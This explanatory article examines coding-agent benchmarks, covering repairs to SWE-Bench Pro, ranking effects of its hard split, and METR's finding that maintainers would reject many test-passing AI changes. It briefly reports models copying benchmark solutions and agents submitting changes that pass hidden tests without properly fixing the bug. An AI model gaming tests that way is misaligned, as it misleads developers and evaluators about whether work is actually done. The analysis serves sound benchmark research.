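| The tests require something the instructions leave out | A program that lists Mac apps has to report "Sample", but nothing tells the agent to drop the ending from "Sample.app" | 119 | 22 |
| The instructions contradict the tests | The instructions say a function receives one element of a page, but the test gives it a whole document | 10 | 5 |
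| The instructions give away the solution | The agent learns which block of code to change in which function | 18 | 4 |
| The tests check too little | The tests of a cache, which should store data for reuse, cover only errors, so a cache that stores nothing passes | 1 | 33 |
| The grader or test environment is faulty | A required program is missing, so the test never runs and the grader records a failure | 228 | 19 |
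| Other | Rewording that fixes no particular fault | 15 | 6 |

The total of 480 is 66% of the original tasks, but not all of them were broken. For 223 of the repaired tasks, the team changed only the grading files, often just to run fewer irrelevant tests. The first four rows, which cover faults in the instructions or tests, add up to 212 tasks, or 29% of the original tasks. That is close to OpenAI's estimate, although the two teams used different categories and may have picked different tasks.

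Having a second engineer solve each task is a good check that the instructions contain enough information. It can't detect instructions that contain too much, because an engineer who has been told the answer will also pass, and it can't detect tests that accept bad code. The failure audit in step 1 misses both problems too, because it covers only failed attempts. The comparison of instructions and tests did check for lenient tests, but if the forum reviewer was right about how common they were, some of the 642 tasks probably still have them, which would make scores on the revised version somewhat too high.

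The same models score far higher on the revised version. Morph, a company that sells access to coding models, lists a developer-reported score of 63.2% for Claude Sonnet 5 on the original tasks, and Dan and colleagues measured 93.2% on the revised ones. Removing the 89 bad tasks explains only part of the increase, because even if Sonnet 5 had failed all of them, its score would have risen only to 72%. The other 21 points must come from the repairs or from differences in how the two groups ran the model. In one set of 27 tasks with repaired instructions, every configuration had failed the same 18 before the repair, and all the leading systems now solve 15 of those.

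### What the auditors had at stake

Almost everyone who examined SWE-Bench Pro had a commercial interest in the result. Scale's reputation depended partly on the benchmark. Jeff Da was a joint first author of both versions, the first while at Scale and the second while at Reflection AI. According to Morph, Reflection's model Beam 1.0 appears in rankings based on the original tasks, but Dan and colleagues give no result for it on the revised tasks.

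OpenAI had reason to dislike the original benchmark, on which its GPT-5.6 Sol scored 64.6% against 80.0% for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, according to Morph's list of developer-reported scores. The Stack's *OpenAI wants new AI benchmarks to replace Scale's "broken" tests* notes that OpenAI released GPT-5.6 Sol the same week it withdrew its recommendation of the benchmark. Scale's own engineers later found similarly widespread faults, which is good evidence that OpenAI's audit was broadly right, even though the timing looks convenient.

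In May the company Datacurve had reported that SWE-Bench Pro's graders gave wrong verdicts in about a third of the attempts it reviewed. VentureBeat covered the finding alongside Datacurve's launch of DeepSWE, a rival benchmark. Cursor also prefers its own benchmark, but its study is more convincing because Cursor's model, Composer 2.5, lost about 21 points when the models could no longer access the fixes, more than any other model.

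### Why strong models expose the faults

A test that rejects correct code does no harm to a model that can't write correct code. Suppose 10% of a benchmark's tasks have such tests, and a model writes correct code for a share *q* of all tasks, faulty or not. The share of its failures that the tests cause is then

0.1*q* ÷ (1 − *q* + 0.1*q*)

| Tasks the model really solves | Reported score | Failures caused by faulty tests |
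|---|---|---|
| 20% | 18% | 2% |
| 60% | 54% | 13% |
| 95% | 85.5% | 66% |

The same faulty tests are in every row. Someone who reads 20 of the weakest model's failures will probably find none caused by a faulty test, while about 13 of 20 failures by the strongest model will be. This may explain why people who checked SWE-Bench Pro in 2025, when the best models solved less than half of it, missed so many faults. In the revision, the audit of strong agents' failed attempts flagged 39 tasks that the comparison of instructions and tests had missed.

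Strong models are also better at auditing benchmarks. OpenAI says they can inspect tests, code and failed attempts at a depth that was previously too expensive. Some of the faults found in 2026 may therefore have been possible to find in 2025, given enough time.

A benchmark therefore still needs maintenance after agents score very highly on it. Nadgir, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) reached this conclusion in *Life After Benchmark Saturation* with CORE-Bench, in which agents try to reproduce the results of research papers from their code and data. Once agents scored very highly, the researchers corrected faults in the hardest version. They also added 19 tasks, some from new fields such as physics and engineering, to see whether the agents' success carried over.

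### How 51 tasks change the ranking

Dan and colleagues also report scores on a "Hard split" of the 642 tasks, made up of 51 that several kinds of model had failed. The last column below gives the results on the remaining tasks, calculated from the other two scores.

| System | Harness | All 642 tasks | Hard split, 51 tasks | Other 591 tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | Claude Code | 99.4% | 98.0% | 99.5% |
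| GPT-6 Astra | Codex | 96.9% | 90.2% | 97.5% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | mini-swe-agent | 94.9% | 58.8% | 98.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | Claude Code | 93.2% | 88.2% | 93.6% |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | mini-swe-agent | 87.2% | 52.9% | 90.2% |

On the full set, Gemini 3.8 Flash is slightly ahead of Sonnet 5. Their 95% confidence intervals overlap (92.9% to 96.3% for Gemini and 91.4% to 94.9% for Sonnet 5), and the difference of 11 tasks could easily be luck. On the Hard split, Sonnet 5 leads by 29 points. That split has only 51 tasks, so the intervals are wide (roughly 45% to 71% for Gemini and 77% to 94% for Sonnet 5), but they don't overlap.

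Hard tasks make up 8% of the full set. If they made up more than about 13%, and each system's success rates on both kinds of task didn't change, Sonnet 5 would lead overall. The overall leader therefore depends on how many hard tasks the designers happened to include.

The Hard split contains 21 of Gemini's 33 failures but only six of Sonnet 5's 44. One possible reason is how the researchers chose the tasks. A task qualified if at least two of five model families failed it, and experts then removed three of the 54 candidates. The rule excludes tasks that only one family failed, so it favours a system whose failures are unusual over one that fails the same tasks as other systems.

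The rule could also penalise any system whose own failures helped to select the tasks. In an extreme hypothetical case, two equally good systems each fail a random 5% of tasks, and the designers build a hard split from the first system's failures. The first system then scores 0% on that split and the second about 95%, though both would score about 95% if they tried again. Luck also matters in the real benchmark. When Dan and colleagues ran three models in three harnesses, about 65% of the variation in success came from how individual attempts turned out, rather than from the overall effects of the task, model or harness.

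Dan and colleagues don't name the five families or say whether the published scores come from new attempts. If Gemini 3.8 Flash was one of the models used for selection and Sonnet 5 was not, the split would be biased against Gemini. After choosing the 51 tasks, the team also edited the instructions for 39 of them, so some may no longer be hard for the reason they were chosen. There is no evidence that anyone designed the rule to favour a particular company, but the 29-point gap may well shrink in a new run.

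The harness is another possible cause. Sonnet 5 ran in Anthropic's own Claude Code, and Gemini in the simpler mini-swe-agent, which stops any command after 30 seconds. Gemini reached the 50-minute limit on 78 tasks and failed 13 of them, so lack of time may explain some of its 33 failures. Of three other models that each ran in three harnesses, two solved nearly the same number of Hard tasks in each, but Inkling solved 21, 29 or 32 of the 51, depending on the harness. A poor match between model and harness could explain much of Gemini's deficit, although Kimi K3, running in mini-swe-agent, equalled Sonnet 5's Hard score.

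Replacing a whole benchmark can also reorder a ranking, even when the agents themselves haven't changed. In June 2026, the analytics firm Artificial Analysis replaced SWE-Bench Pro with DeepSWE in its index of coding agents because some models had copied solutions. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken*, GPT-5.5 in Codex rose from 65 to 76 points and overtook Opus 4.8 in Claude Code, which had 73. The current index uses neither benchmark, according to Artificial Analysis' *Coding Agent Index Methodology*.

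### What a score of 99.4% can still measure

Claude Opus 5 fails four of the 642 tasks, and Claude Fable 5.1 fails six, a score of 99.1%. The benchmark can't establish which is better, and even the Hard split doesn't separate the top four systems. The high scores show that the best agents now rarely fail this kind of task. But the tasks come with detailed requirements, and the repairs added more. Deng and colleagues pointed out that their main tests measured how well models carry out a specified change, not how well they resolve ambiguity. An agent has to resolve ambiguity when a developer gives it only a two-line complaint from a customer.

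The benchmark is still useful for comparing cheaper and smaller models, which score from 87% to 97.5%. It is also useful for comparing token use among systems that solve about the same number of tasks. Kimi K3 used 2.6 million tokens per solved task in mini-swe-agent and 1.3 million in another harness, Pi, where its score was only 1.5 points lower. This comparison would be less informative if many tasks were impossible, since an agent can use many tokens on a task whose tests reject every correct answer.

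Near-perfect scores also make it easier to notice when a product gets worse. The formula for comparing two versions of a model requires about 9,500 tasks per version to detect a fall from 60% to 58%, but only about 610 to detect one from 99.4% to 97.4%. A company could run the 642 tasks before each update and investigate if its agent failed a dozen more than usual. This would catch a broken tool or a badly chosen setting, but it could miss a fault that affects only harder work.

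## Code that passes the tests but would not be accepted

Even good hidden tests check only what code does when it runs. Suppose an agent fixes a bug by copying a 40-line function into a second file and changing one line of the copy. Every test passes, but the next person who finds a fault in that function will have to fix it in two places, and may not know about the second. A maintainer would probably send the change back. To find out how often maintainers would reject code that passes the tests, METR had them review AI-written changes that had passed the tests of SWE-bench Verified, and published the results in March 2026.

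### What the maintainers saw

Four maintainers reviewed 296 changes that five models had written for 95 of the benchmark's 500 tasks. Two of the maintainers were from scikit-learn, one was from Sphinx, which produces documentation, and one was from pytest, which tests Python code. Of the changes, 265 had passed the hidden tests. The other 31 had failed, and METR used them to check whether the tests were rejecting good code. The tasks were small, with human fixes that changed about 17 lines on average. The models scored about as well on these 95 tasks as on all 500, so the sample wasn't unusually hard.

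The maintainers saw each change as a pull request in a private GitHub copy of the project, restored to its state at the time of the bug report. METR didn't tell them who or what had written it. They knew that the changes had passed a set of tests, but they couldn't run the project's usual automatic checks. METR told them to review as they normally would, except that they should ignore missing tests, because nobody had asked the agents to write any. This exception made the review more lenient than a real one. For each change, the maintainers accepted it or asked for corrections, gave their main reason, and estimated how close it was to being acceptable.

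METR mixed in 47 human-written changes that the projects had accepted at the time. The maintainers knew that some changes came from people, but not which ones.

### From a raw rate to an adjusted one

The maintainers accepted only 32 of the 47 human changes (68%). On average they thought these changes were 90% of the way to being acceptable, so many of the rejections were probably close decisions that another reviewer, or the same one on another day, might have made differently.

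To correct for this, METR divides every acceptance rate by 68%. If the maintainers accept 34% of a model's changes, its adjusted rate is 34 ÷ 68, or 50%. The test scores stay the same, because all of the human changes pass the tests. METR counts every AI change that fails the tests as rejected.

| | Pass the hidden tests | Accepted by maintainers | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human changes | 100% | 68% | 32 |
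| AI changes, raw | 58% | 23% | 35 |
| AI changes, adjusted | 58% ÷ 1.00 = 58% | 23% ÷ 0.68 = 34% | 24 |

The AI averages in the table follow from the two gaps that METR reports, 34.9 points before the correction and 24.2 after it. By these averages, maintainers accepted 23 of every 58 passing changes and rejected the other 60% or so. The correction lowers the rejected share to about 42%. METR says that "roughly half" would not be merged.

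The correction is rough because 47 changes are a small sample. The 95% confidence interval for the 68% runs from about 54% to 80%, and METR's margins of error don't include this uncertainty. The adjusted gap would be about 15 points if the true rate were 54%, and about 29 if it were 80%. The gap is therefore real, but 24.2 points is only a rough estimate of its size.

Dividing by 68% also assumes that maintainers are as likely to reject a good AI change as a good human one. The human changes were already part of the projects, so maintainers may have recognised some and accepted them too readily, which would make the correction too small. The human changes had also usually been reviewed and revised before the projects accepted them, whereas the agents had one attempt. METR says it is therefore not comparing people and AI under equal conditions.

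Some changes that failed the tests may also have been acceptable. OpenAI's audit found faulty tests in at least 16% of the benchmark's tasks. In METR's check of failed changes, the maintainers found a valid fix for only one of 27 tasks, and METR's results hardly changed when it allowed for errors at that rate. However, METR had not chosen those tasks at random, and one in 27 is compatible with a true rate of nearly 20%.

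### Results by model

METR also expressed the difference as a time horizon, the length of task that a model completes half the time, with length measured by how long a person would need. It fitted a curve for each model:

*P*(success) = 1 ÷ (1 + *e*^(−(*a* − *b* log *t*)))

Here *t* is the time a person needs, and *a* and *b* are chosen to fit the results. The curve crosses 50% where log *t* = *a* ÷ *b*.

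| Model | Changes that passed the tests | Time horizon by the tests | Time horizon by the maintainers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 30 | 4 minutes | 2 minutes |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 51 | 31 minutes | 6 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4 | 60 | 35 minutes | 4 minutes |
| GPT-5 | 61 | 39 minutes | 2 minutes |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 63 | 50 minutes | 8 minutes |

The last three models passed nearly the same number of tasks (60, 61 and 63), but the maintainers judged GPT-5 much worse on code quality than the Claude models.

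Sonnet 4.5's horizon is about six times as long when measured by the tests as when measured by the maintainers' judgments, which sounds far worse than a gap of 24 points. Both figures can be right because success falls slowly as tasks get longer. If success drops about 10 points each time task length doubles, a model that does 25 points worse at every length will reach 50% on tasks about one-sixth as long. The exact horizons in minutes are not very reliable, because most tasks in the benchmark are of similar length and METR had to extend the curves beyond its data.

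### Why the maintainers said no

The maintainers sorted their rejections by main reason. They rejected some changes for "code quality" because the code was too long or ignored the project's conventions. Other changes solved the problem but broke something else in the project. The most serious cases were changes that did not properly fix the reported bug, even though they passed every hidden test.

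The mix of failures changed between models. Claude 3.7 Sonnet passed many more tests than 3.5 Sonnet, but the maintainers also found more of its passing changes to be functionally wrong. Opus 4 got few additional changes accepted, but on many tasks where 3.7 Sonnet had failed the tests, Opus 4 failed only on code quality. Sonnet 4.5 improved mainly in code quality. The acceptance rate alone would not show Opus 4's progress, because it counts a change that needs a tidier layout the same as one that doesn't work.

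Some of the rejections were for more than minor problems, though. METR also tried counting a change as a success if the maintainer thought it was more than 80% of the way to being acceptable. This standard is fairly lenient, since about 85% of the human changes met it, but the models' scores under it were still only about half of their test scores.

### How far the result reaches

Two of the three projects had a single reviewer. The adjusted gap was 18 points for scikit-learn, 23 for Sphinx and 43 for pytest, and nobody can tell whether pytest's standards are higher or its one reviewer was stricter. METR's margins of error cover chance variation between changes but not between maintainers, so four other reviewers might have produced a noticeably different average.

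The agents also worked in only one harness and could not respond to feedback. In normal use, a developer passes a review comment such as "please reuse the existing function" to the agent, which may need only a minute to comply. METR doesn't claim that the models were incapable of writing acceptable code, and thinks better instructions would probably have solved many of the quality problems.

The study helps explain the slowdown in METR's first trial. The slowdown was hard to believe because the best models at the time could solve 40% to 52% of the tasks in SWE-bench Verified. It is easier to believe if many of those solutions needed more work before a maintainer would accept them.

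The models date from mid-2024 to September 2025, so the acceptance rates are no guide to agents in late 2026. METR's *Notas de investigación*, the Spanish version of its list of research notes, which runs to 30 November 2026, includes no repeat of the review with newer models. The firms in Hua's study of Fable 5 merged more than 90% of pull requests, but developers had chosen the tasks and could correct the code before and during review. That figure doesn't show how often maintainers would accept an agent's unaided first attempt.

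### Was acceptance improving more slowly?

METR's fitted trends show test scores rising by about 28 percentage points a year and adjusted acceptance by about 18. The 9.6-point difference has a 95% interval from roughly -1 to +20, so it could be due to chance. It shrinks to 4.1 points if the comparison includes only models that were the best available at release, and it reverses for scikit-learn. METR calls this weak evidence that acceptance was improving more slowly.

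Measuring both trends in points also favours the test scores, because they are higher to begin with. Relative to their own averages, acceptance improved at least as fast as the test score, rising by about 55% a year compared with about 49%.

The Entropic Thoughts blog post *Are LLMs not getting better?* goes much further than METR, concluding from the same acceptance rates that models had not improved at programming for over a year. It compares three descriptions of the rates: a steady rise, a single jump in late 2024, and no change. Each description was fitted to the rates with one model left out at a time, then used to predict the missing rate. The average squared error was 0.0129 for the steady rise, 0.0117 for the jump and 0.0100 for no change.

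The square roots of these errors give a typical miss of about 11 percentage points for the steady rise and 10 for the flat line. That difference is small, because with 95 tasks, chance alone makes each model's raw rate uncertain by about eight points either way. The method also puts a rising line at a disadvantage. Claude 3.5 Sonnet came out about eight months before the next model in the study, so when it is left out, the line must be extended far back from four models released within seven months of each other.

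The result favoring the flat line is also a problem for the post's own argument. A flat line would mean no improvement since mid-2024, yet the author sees a possible jump later that year. A test that misses a jump its author can see on the chart isn't sensitive enough to rule out progress in 2025. Five models can show at most that any rise in acceptance during 2025 was too small, or the data too noisy, for this study to detect it.

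When *Are LLMs not getting better?* also appeared on the forum LessWrong, readers raised other objections. One pointed out that the sample mixes companies' top models with cheaper ones, which could hide a trend, and that it ends just before Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6, when many users noticed a jump in quality. The author replied that there may have been a jump, but that people had made similar claims throughout 2025. Neither side had acceptance rates for the newer models.

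### Grading with a checklist

Maintainers' time is scarce, so some benchmark designers write a rubric, a checklist of what a good reviewer would look for, and have a model check each point. SWE Atlas, which Scale AI published in May 2026, combines rubrics with tests in 284 tasks from 18 open-source projects. The tasks are to answer questions about a codebase, write tests, or refactor code (improve its structure without changing what it does).

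For a refactoring task, the grader runs the project's tests to check that nothing broke. A model then checks the agent's work against a list of yes-or-no items, about 17 on average, such as whether the agent removed the duplicated code and deleted the old definitions. The agent passes only if its work satisfies the tests and every required item. Tests can't detect most of these items, because unused code doesn't change how a program runs.

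Raghavendra and colleagues found that each model would have passed 60% to 80% of the refactoring tasks if only the tests had counted. When the rubrics counted too, the best system, Claude Opus 4.7 in Claude Code, passed 49%, and Gemini 3 Flash in a simpler harness passed 10%. This is the closest equivalent to METR's comparison for 2026 models, and it also shows a large gap between passing the tests and meeting a reviewer's standards.

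The grader checked the agents' own tests differently, running them once on working code, where they should pass, and once with the part they were meant to test disabled, where they should fail. On this task, the rubrics lowered success by a further 10 to 15 points, mainly because the tests missed unusual cases. Models followed project-wide conventions fairly well but often failed to reuse helper functions from the same part of the code, like the agent that copied a function instead of calling it.

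Part of the gap comes from all-or-nothing scoring, which makes small shortcomings look large, as it does in hiring tests. If the only flaw is a leftover line, a maintainer might accept the code and mention the line in a comment.

One question about a codebase shows how strict the grading can be. The agent had to explain why an email service sometimes sent replies to the wrong user. GPT-5.4 started the software, created two contacts with the same reply address, sent four test replies and showed how one reached the wrong person. That would have been enough for a user who only wanted to know the cause, but GPT-5.4 failed the task because it never tried a reply that matched no contact.

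Like narrow tests, rubrics can require the one design that their writer had in mind. To limit this, three experts reviewed every task, and the team dropped any item that two of them considered invalid, ambiguous or too prescriptive. A maintainer's verdict is still better evidence of whether a project would accept the code.

### Where nobody can check the answer quickly

METR's newer work suggests why test scores and acceptance might diverge. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) updated METR's time horizons in November and added tasks that depend on judgement. Progress was as fast as ever on work with checkable answers. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that models such as GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the length of task they can finish doubles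 roughly every 3.6 months.

Models did less well on the judgement tasks. In one, they had to design new tests of AI systems for METR's researchers to use. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR's staff found none of the designs useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. But they were improving on these tasks too. METR rated Claude Opus 5.5's designs "borderline above the bar", while a year earlier models had been "clearly below" it.

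A likely cause is reinforcement learning, a form of training in which a model makes many attempts and the successful ones shape its later behaviour. It works best when a computer can immediately check whether an attempt succeeded, for example by running tests on code. There is no quick check for whether a design will be easy to change in two years. A model trained this way could therefore improve faster at passing tests than at writing code that maintainers want.

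METR's evidence for this is weak when it comes to ordinary programming. It used only a few judgement tasks, from AI research and philosophy. Most of the human times for the long checkable tasks are estimates.

OpenAI found a similar gap when it examined how coding agents perform for its own researchers in *Research acceleration* (2026). Udinmwen (2026), in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*, reports that the agents completed 46% of research tasks lasting two to four hours. They succeeded at 79% of checks on training runs but failed 75% of complex coding tasks for inference (running a trained model). Slow feedback probably doesn't fully explain the inference failures, because engineers can usually time inference code, and Claude did very well on Anthropic's hiring test by doing that. Real projects also involve large private codebases and requirements that nobody has written down.

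### One agent, two standards

Whether an agent saves a developer time can depend on the developer's standard for usable code. In an invented example, a task takes 60 minutes by hand. Reading the agent's attempt takes 15 minutes, and if the attempt is unusable, the developer does the whole task by hand. If a share *p* of attempts is usable, the average time is 15 + 60 × (1 − *p*) minutes. The table uses the average rates from METR's review.

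| What the developer counts as usable | Share of attempts | Average time with the agent |
|---|---|---|
| Code that passes the hidden tests | 58% | 40 minutes |
| Code a maintainer would accept, adjusted rate | 34% | 55 minutes |
| Code a maintainer would accept, raw rate | 23% | 61 minutes |

The agent's 58% score is accurate, but how much time it saves depends on the standard its code has to meet. A developer building a prototype saves a third of the time, while a strict maintainer loses a minute per task and is right to complain. One LessWrong reader described having both standards. Most of that reader's AI-written pull requests would probably not get into a large professional project, but on a one-person project the reader merges all of them and deals with any problems later.

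The strict maintainer's result also depends on throwing away every unusable attempt. If repairing one took 20 minutes instead of 60, the average would fall from 61 minutes to about 30. A clumsy layout may well be that quick to repair, but a change based on a misunderstanding of the bug may be quicker to delete than to repair.
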